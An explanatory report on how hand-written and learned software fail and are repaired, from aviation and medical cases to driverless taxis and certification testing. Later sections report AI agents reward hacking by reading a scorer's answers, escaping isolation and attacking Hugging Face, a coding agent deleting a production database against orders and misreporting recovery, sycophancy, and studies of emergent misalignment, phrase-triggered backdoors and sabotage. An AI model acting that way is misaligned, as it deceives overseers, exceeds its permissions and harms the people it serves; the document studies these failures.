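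Airbus's notice to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, located the weakness in one type of ELAC hardware when it ran L104, the newest software version. Airbus had determined that going back to the previous version removed the risk, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*. The European regulator ordered airlines to make the change before each affected aircraft's next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft needed it, as ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reported, and the software change took a few hours at most, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. The repair was fast because airlines could return to a version that had already been in service.

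The cause is less certain than the repair suggests. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued by the European regulator in July 2026, still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The US account mentions a concern about the design of the ELAC software and describes the investigation as ongoing. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigator, reports that the event coincided with a probable switchover from one ELAC to another. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus allege that the airline knew of a recurring fault during switchovers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, but no investigator has established this. Radiation and a switchover could both have played a part, for instance if corrupted data caused the switchover.

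### A rule that trusted one sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly showed that it was too high.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. Boeing added MCAS to compensate. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was above a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

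On the first aircraft, operated by Lion Air, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who could not keep up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The day before, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

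An early version of MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees, and it acted only if a second sign of trouble, a high g-force, was present. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it needed more force, and dropped the g-force condition. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct unwanted tail movement within seconds, so one sensor seemed sufficient.

Boeing and the FAA diagnosed the problem quickly, and within ten days of the first crash they had warned pilots that a false sensor reading could make the aircraft trim its nose down repeatedly. Boeing began to change the software, but the MAX kept flying, and the second crash came four months later. The FAA did not approve the repaired aircraft until November 2020. The repair required no new discovery about how the old software worked. The new MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ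 by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

### What aviation's software record covers

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) present aviation as a model for regulating AI. They write that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178, the industry's standard for airborne software.

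The 737 MAX does not contradict this claim if "software failure" means only that code departed from its requirements. MCAS read one sensor, moved the tail and repeated the movement, as Boeing required. DO-178 mainly covers whether software meets its requirements, which are set at an earlier stage covered by other standards, so correct code can still implement a dangerous requirement. The investigators criticised the design of MCAS, the safety assessment, the maintenance and the training, but they did not report that the code departed from its requirements.

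The distinction makes no difference to passengers, since both aircraft crashed while certified software was carrying out its instructions. The record is good evidence that aviation has almost eliminated coding errors as a cause of crashes, which is a real achievement, but it is poor evidence that the rules are safe. The record also looks better because of how failures are counted, since a failure is blamed on the requirement whenever the code correctly follows a bad one. In the UK flight-planning program, by contrast, the requirement was sound but the code didn't implement it. DO-178 is meant to catch such errors, but it doesn't apply to ground systems.

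### Classes of failure

Engineers classify failures because each class needs a different safeguard.

| Class | Example | Typical safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing requirement | MCAS relying on one sensor | Working out the effect of a false value from each sensor |
| Requirement lost in coding | Missing logic for duplicate waypoints | A test for every requirement |
| Unforeseen input | The exact combination of waypoints in the Paris plan | Setting aside any input that causes an error |
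| Interaction between correct parts | The queue that kept resending the plan | Testing the parts together, including restarts |
| Timing | The delayed Enactor at AWS | Checking and acting in one step |
| Hardware corruption | The A320, if Airbus is right | Check bits, spare copies, limits on plausible values |
| Identical faults in identical copies | The UK backup system | Separately written software |

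Most large failures belong to several classes at once. Without the queue, for example, the UK outage might have ended with the first restart. Reading one program line by line works best for finding the faults in the first two rows. Timing and interaction faults are harder to find this way because each part can look correct by itself. The two-threshold thermostat is easy to predict partly because it has no other parts to interact with.

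Repairs to written software can be very narrow. Within hours, NERL's engineers could filter out plans like the one that had caused the outage, without changing how the system handled any others. But a larger rewrite can remove a protection that nobody knew they were relying on, as happened with the check that vanished in 2021.

### When written rules were opaque

The investigators in these cases could question the manufacturers and obtain records. Written rules may be of little help to people without this access. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

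The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. One fault appeared when an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the setting to electrons within about eight seconds, while the magnets were still adjusting. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program missed it, and the machine could fire the strong beam with no target in the way. Operators who typed slowly did not trigger the fault. A physicist and an operator at a Texas hospital reproduced it only in April 1986, after two patients there had received overdoses. They had to practise until they could type the correction fast enough.

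Another fault involved a counter that should have been zero only when the machine was ready. The program added 1 to it on every pass through a setup routine, but the counter had only eight bits, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that instant, the program skipped a check of the equipment's position. Investigators identified this fault only after another overdose in January 1987.

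The Therac-25's faults took a long time to find, even though its software was small. One programmer had written most of it, with little documentation. Its error messages often consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number, and they appeared so often that operators were used to dismissing them. AECL, the manufacturer, told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. After an accident in 1985 it blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It had also removed independent hardware safeguards that earlier models had. In one of those models, the same fault in handling typed input only blew a fuse.

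The Post Office's Horizon system, which Fujitsu supplied, shows how long an institution can hide such errors. From 1999, Horizon kept the accounts of thousands of UK branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the person running the branch responsible. More than 900 people were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon, and many others lost their savings or businesses.

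Some of the faults were easy to describe once found. In 2015, a clerk in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 when the screen did not move on. She pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Branch staff could not see the code or the full transaction records. The system was also large and changed often, which made it hard for outsiders to connect one branch's problem with another's.

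Fujitsu had a log of known errors in Horizon, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely. For years the Post Office denied that remote access existed and insisted that Horizon was reliable. It told many people who complained that nobody else had reported a problem. In December 2019, after a lawsuit by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

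English law made denial easier because, for most of this period, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The accused needed Fujitsu's error logs to provide that evidence, but the Post Office, which was often also the prosecutor, did not disclose them.

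## How learned systems fail, and how they are repaired

When the UK flight-planning program received a plan it could not process, it stopped and alerted an engineer. A learned system rarely gives such a warning. A network multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, and its output has the same form whether it is right or wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, mention an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation. Both texts were fluent, so nothing in the software would have marked them as errors.

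A learned system's failure usually can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that software failures are systematic, unlike the random failures of worn parts. They have a definite cause, which only a design change can remove. A learned system's failures are systematic too, but the part of the design that needs changing is often a large set of parameters that nobody wrote. The cause may be only a tendency to give the wrong output in a fraction of certain cases, for example because the system learned a shortcut from its training data.

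### A pedestrian the software never recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was running experimental driving software, with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then tracked her.

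| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
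| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Developers usually use learned components to label objects. "Bicycle" is an understandable label for a person walking beside one at night, but the software did not apply it consistently, and it never applied "pedestrian". It reported no fault during the trip.

Hand-written rules made these label changes far more dangerous. Software needs at least two positions to calculate an object's speed and direction, but each time the label changed, Uber's software treated the woman as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. It assumed that an object labelled "other" was standing still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. As a result, the sensors had tracked her for more than four seconds before the software predicted that she would be in the car's way. A steady "pedestrian" label would have helped, but the software would still have had to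 infer her path from her movement alone, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

By then the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from her. Stopping from speed v within a distance d takes a constant deceleration of

a = v² / (2d)

which here comes to about 8.5 m/s². Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². Another rule suppressed braking for one second in such an emergency, so that the software could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. After that second, a further rule prevented hard braking because it could no longer avoid the crash, only soften it. The car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down at her phone, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph.

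This was a mixed failure. The unstable labels were a weakness in recognition, which better training can reduce. The discarded positions and delayed braking came from bad requirements that the code carried out correctly, as with MCAS. Uber had added the one-second delay because it expected false alarms, but the delay made things worse when the software was late to recognize a real danger.

The hand-written rules were easy to repair. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake even when that can only make a crash less severe. It also phased out the delay, and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. When Uber simulated the crash with its software of September 2018, the car recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original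 moment of impact. Recognition had also improved by then, so the simulation doesn't show how much the rule changes contributed.

### School buses and a repair that did not hold

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly broke this rule in Austin, often after first reacting to the bus. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, cars that had stopped or were stopping would move off again before the bus had switched off its signals.

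Waymo wrote to Austin's school district on 5 November 2025 that software updates were in place. The district later replied that it had counted 19 illegal school bus passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. Waymo updated the software again on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company refused the district's request to suspend service and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. In December, Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

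School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour session in which Waymo tested two cars with seven school buses. The official who supplied the buses said two or three more violations followed.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB has since added an incident of 25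 March to its investigation.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

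These two statements can both be true, because a repair of this kind may lower the rate of an error without eliminating it. Judging it takes time as well. If violations occur independently at an average of 1.5 a week, the chance of a week with none is

P(0) = e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

so a single clean week proves little. Three clean weeks in a row would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time. On that basis, seven months without a citation is good evidence of a real improvement, although that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation is not the same as a violation recorded by a camera on a bus. The raw number of incidents after the repair also says little without the number of buses the cars encountered. Pan and colleagues make the same complaint about incident reports on AI in general.

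It is unclear how much of the fault lay in learned components. Waymo called it a software issue, and its recall report mentions features meant to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. Two sensible behaviours may therefore have conflicted near a bus, and either could have been learned or written by programmers.

School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of such violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. A single update can fix a fault across Waymo's whole fleet, or introduce one, whereas thousands of human drivers would have to change their habits one by one.

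### Pursuing the score

Training adjusts a system to earn a high score, but that score never perfectly measures what its designers want. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In an example that OpenAI published in 2016, a program learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

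Language-model agents have done similar things with programming tasks. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to make programs run faster. In one run, o3 found the already calculated correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it. A user who looked only at the score would have thought the work was excellent. METR found reward hacking in about 30 percent of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

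The most serious case so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice target and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, so agents could pass them only by deceiving the scorer. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

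Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for METR. They concluded that the agents apparently attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They had already worked out the data they were supposed to bring back, but assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

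No alarm identified the attackers at the time. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The conclusion about motive needs some caution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Written reasoning can also omit what influenced a decision. But the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and most of those from before the attack were about cheating the scorer or solving the tasks. This is stronger evidence than one agent's account of itself.

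Identifying an agent's motive also leaves the root cause unexplained. The behaviour may come from training that rewarded agents for passing automatic checks by any means, but nobody has shown this publicly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The inquiry into the UK flight-planning failure was also slow, but it identified a specific piece of missing logic, whereas an investigation of a training run may identify only a probable cause.

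### An instruction that did not hold

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his production database, which held live data, despite instructions forbidding it. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored it himself. It also wrote that it had "panicked", which is how a person might explain such a mistake but is not evidence of what happened in the model. Rabanser and colleagues cite the incident as an example of unreliability in deployment. Most of what is publicly known comes from Lemkin's posts and Replit's response, and no independent investigation has established why the agent deleted the database.

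The general mechanism is easier to describe. An instruction to a language model is text that the model reads along with everything else. It makes the forbidden action less probable, but the action remains available. Suppose an agent disregards an instruction on one in 1,000 of the occasions when it matters, independently each time. Over 1,000 such occasions, the chance that it does so at least once is

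1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

By contrast, if the agent's account has no permission to delete data, the database rejects a delete command regardless of what the agent has read or written. Replit's main remedy was similar. It announced that it would automatically separate development databases from those holding live data, which protects customers without changing the model.

### What a repair changes

An engineer repairs a written rule by editing it, and colleagues can read the edit before anyone uses it. For example, Boeing's new condition that both sensors must agree takes one sentence to state. A developer can retrain a learned system with more data or a different reward, or leave its parameters alone and limit what it may do. Pan and colleagues count both as repairs.

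Restrictions are quick to apply and easy to understand, but they remove part of the system's intended function. Developers often use them while they work on a better repair. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) published a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The following month, NHTSA (2026) published a notice covering 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo was still developing the remedy in both cases, and in the second it changed the scope of operation in the meantime.

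Retraining can repair the behaviour itself, but its effects are harder to contain. Suppose the fitted thermostat heats a room that is already at 26 °C, and an engineer trains it further on that case. Let z(x) be the total that the output unit converts into a probability for input x. A small training step on x changes the total for any other input x′ by approximately

Δz(x′) ≈ −η · ∂L/∂z(x) · Σₖ [∂z(x)/∂θₖ · ∂z(x′)/∂θₖ]

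where the sum runs over all 113 parameters. The change is zero only if the products in the sum happen to cancel. One of the parameters is the constant in the output unit, which is added to the total for every input, so its product is always 1. Lowering that constant to stop the heating in the warm room also makes heating slightly less likely in a cold one. The engineer can include the old logs in the new training to hold the other decisions in place, but this protects only situations like those in the logs. In the two-threshold thermostat, a new rule to ignore readings below −10 °C has no effect on any reading above that.

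*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes the CACE principle, short for "changing anything changes everything". If one input to a model starts to behave differently, retraining may change the weight given to all the others. The principle also covers the choice of training data and the settings of the training procedure. The paper warns against repairing one model by placing another on top of it. Suppose a vision model underestimates distances by 10 percent, and a second team compensates in its own model. If the first team then corrects the error, the second model will overestimate distances, and the whole system will be worse even though one part has improved.

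OpenAI encountered a side effect of this sort in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Automatic tests and a trial with some users had produced good results, although a few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. Within days OpenAI restored the previous version, the same remedy that Airbus chose for the A320. OpenAI later said that the added rewards had together weakened an existing reward that had kept flattery in check.

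A change to a learned system can have effects anywhere, so Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about a system's reliability stops being valid when its model, its tools or the documents it consults change. Written software also needs retesting after changes, as the UK flight-planning program showed. But programmers can divide code into parts that communicate only in specified ways, which limits the effects of most edits, while a network's parameters have no comparable boundaries.

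### Narrow training with wide effects

Further training can have side effects far removed from the behaviour that developers set out to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. Some answers praised mass murderers, recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave humanity.

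On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice when the original model's answers did not. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, about 6 percent were misaligned.

In control experiments, a model trained on secure code showed no such change. Neither did one trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class on computer security. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the change, which depended on the answers deceiving someone who had asked for help. The team also trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. Its answers to other questions were misaligned only when that phrase was present, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

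Other groups have reproduced the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found internal features that became more active in the altered models and were associated with morally questionable characters in the original training text. This suggests that the easiest way for a model to reproduce the harmful examples may be to imitate the sort of character who would write them, and such a character would also answer other questions badly.

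The researchers in these studies deliberately chose harmful data, so the results don't show that routine retraining makes models malicious. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), came closer to normal development. The team gave a model information about reward hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that Anthropic knew were vulnerable to such hacks. Once the model had learned to cheat on these tasks, it also behaved badly elsewhere. When asked to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 percent of runs.

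Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked much better. The model still cheated, but it mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere.

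Good behaviour can spread as well. Wang and colleagues found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore an altered model's normal answers, even when the examples came from a different subject. Developers can sometimes correct a wide range of behaviour with little data, which would be impossible in a program where every rule needs its own edit. But it is still difficult to predict how far a given dataset's effects will spread, and in which direction.

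### Crash rates of automated taxis

A system can fail in strange ways and still fail less often than the people it replaces. The best evidence comes from Waymo's taxis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. They also had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, although this figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo's claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, which Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes, is about the same as a 92 percent reduction.

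Most of the study's researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, but the company must report its crashes to NHTSA, so others can check much of the data. The data on human drivers are less certain because people don't report every minor crash to the police, so the study relies on an estimate of how many injuries are missing. Still, the differences are so large that plausible errors would probably not reverse them.

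The study covers too few miles to establish whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. In the United States there is roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance studied. The study also covers only ordinary streets, and the construction-zone fault appeared on motorways. Finally, passengers ride with only the newest version of the software, but the results are averaged over many versions.

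The results also apply to Waymo's whole service, which combines learned recognition and prediction with detailed maps, several kinds of sensor, written limits, remote assistants and a restricted operating area. The low crash rate shows that learned components can be part of a very safe system, but it does not show how safe they would be without the rest. It also leaves out failures that do not cause a crash. The car that passed the school bus on 12 January hit nobody, so a study of crashes would have counted that trip as a success.

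## What can be shown before a system is put into use

Waymo needed tens of millions of driverless miles to build up its crash record, but an aviation authority has to decide whether to approve an aircraft before any such record exists. It can ask the developer for test results, documents showing how the system was built, and occasionally a mathematical proof. Aviation's DO-178C is among the strictest of these procedures for hand-written software, which makes it useful for seeing what evidence a learned system can and can't supply.

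### Tracing and coverage under DO-178C

A safety assessment of the aircraft first gives each program a level, from A to E, according to how much harm its failure could do. At level A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, developers must link the system requirements, two layers of software requirements and the source code to one another. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes these links as running in both directions. Each requirement needs code that carries it out and tests that check it, and each piece of code needs a requirement that explains why it is there. Code without a requirement counts as a fault even if it works correctly. Two-way tracing would probably have exposed both the missing logic for duplicate waypoints in the UK flight-planning program and the earlier check that its customer never knew about.

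Engineers write the tests from the requirements, because tests based on the code would tend to confirm whatever the programmer wrote and could never reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot. They then measure how much of the code the tests have run. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that code the tests have not run may point to a function that nobody asked for. The tutorial covers DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, but DO-178C uses the same measures. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B every decision must also come out both true and false. At level A the tests must show that each condition within a decision independently affects the result, which engineers call modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

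Suppose an aircraft may open its thrust reversers if the left wheels and the right wheels are on the ground, or if a maintenance switch is on. With A for the left wheels, B for the right wheels and C for the switch, the rule is

(A and B) or C

Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | May the reversers open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | Yes |
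| 2 | false | true | false | No |
| 3 | true | false | false | No |
| 4 | false | true | true | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the answer changes, so A affects the answer on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 2 and 4 for C. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. According to the tutorial, the software of five airborne units contained about 20,000 logical expressions. About 81 percent had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years.

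Passing the four tests doesn't prove that the code is right. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)", test 4 catches the mistake, because the faulty code keeps the reversers shut. But the engineers could have chosen a different fourth test, with A true, B false and C true. Paired with test 3, it also shows the independent effect of C, so it satisfies the standard too. With that test instead, the faulty code would pass all four.

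Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called the coverage requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. NASA nevertheless requires the same coverage for its own safety-critical software, unless a project obtains a waiver. The tests are useful because every condition represents a fact about the aircraft, and a person has decided what should follow from it.

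### The same steps applied to a network

"Detect pedestrians" is a reasonable requirement for a car's vision system, but developers can't break it down into detailed requirements as they would for written code. The National Academies ask how anyone would specify that an image contains a car. Labelled training pictures serve as the detailed requirements instead. People draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, but some boxes are missing, badly placed or wrongly named, and these mistakes become mistakes in the requirements. An assessor can read and challenge each of a few hundred written requirements, but can hardly do the same for millions of boxes.

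The code that runs the fitted thermostat is easy to trace, because it has only a few lines that multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero, and each line has an obvious purpose. But the thermostat's behaviour comes from its 113 parameters, and none of them can be traced to a requirement such as "heat below 19.5 °C". An assessor could trace all 113 jointly to the requirement "agree with the logs", but tracing would then reveal no faults, because the parameters that make the thermostat heat a room at 26 °C would have the same justification as all the others.

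Coverage also fails, because it is too easy to achieve. Apart from its loops, the program decides only whether a hidden unit's total is negative, which it does 16 times for each set of readings, and whether p is above 0.5. One set from a cold night and one from a hot afternoon will usually produce both outcomes of both decisions. Each decision has a single condition, so two such tests satisfy even the level A criterion, but the assessor still knows almost nothing about what happens at 26 °C.

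The 2017 paper *DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage as a better measure for networks. It is the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that generating tests to raise this share produced less natural inputs and exposed fewer defects. This is probably because nobody designed the individual units to perform particular functions, so activating one doesn't test anything specific.

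Written software can have the same blind spot when its behaviour depends on data. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes the failure of July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file and 8.5 million Windows systems crashed. The company had validated the code months earlier and released only data that night. A neural network is an extreme case, because almost everything that distinguishes it from other networks is in its data file.

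### How much testing can show

Without useful tracing or coverage, an assessor depends mostly on test results. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

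After 1,000 trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95 percent confident that the system fails less than 0.3 percent of the time. If human drivers have one fatal accident per 80 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 240 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it does better. A single fatal accident would raise the distance to about 380 million miles.

It would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 340 years, and the count would have to start again after any change to the system.

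This limit applies equally to written programs and networks. Butler and Finelli described it in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, without considering learned systems. Their example has a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so even 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

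They also examined shortcuts, such as repairing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In an experiment they cite, the probability that a program failed on an input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years by itself.

Another shortcut is to run several separately written programs and use the majority's answer. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.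 Voting may still help a great deal, but measuring how rarely such programs fail together would take as long as testing a single very reliable one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose an assessor starts out with no idea of the failure rate λ and considers all values equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, high rates have become less plausible, and the weight on each rate is t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another t hours is then

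∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

If the only evidence about a system is that it has run for a year without failing, it has only an even chance of getting through the next year. An assessor can be more confident if other evidence gives good reason to expect a low failure rate.

Confidence in written software comes from tracing, coverage, independent review and sometimes proof. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software. Authorities judge the level A procedure sufficient for functions that may fail only once in a billion hours, but nobody has measured whether the software meets that rate. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses which find accidents sufficiently improbable are often mistaken, and the safety assessment of the 737 MAX is a clear case. Most written programs also come without a proof, and Shaw notes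 that developers usually stop when the software is good enough for its purpose. Even so, the developer of a written program can give an assessor several independent reasons to trust it, while the developer of a large network has little to offer beyond test results and training records.

The limit is much less severe for systems that make decisions rarely but quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same target takes only 16 days of testing. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way. Testing might be much shorter for a learned model that assesses loan applications, if the developer has enough realistic applications with known right answers.

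### Proofs about small networks

The fitted thermostat is small enough for a proof that covers a whole range of readings, whereas a test covers only one set. Suppose the thermostat must never heat when the room is above 25 °C. It heats when the output unit's total is above zero, and within each of the network's regions, of which there are at most 6,885, that total is a single weighted sum of the inputs. A routine calculation called linear programming can find the largest total in the part of each region above 25 °C. If none of these totals is above zero, the thermostat meets the requirement for all readings above 25 °C, including those that nobody tested. If any is above zero, the calculation produces a set of readings at which the thermostat would wrongly heat.

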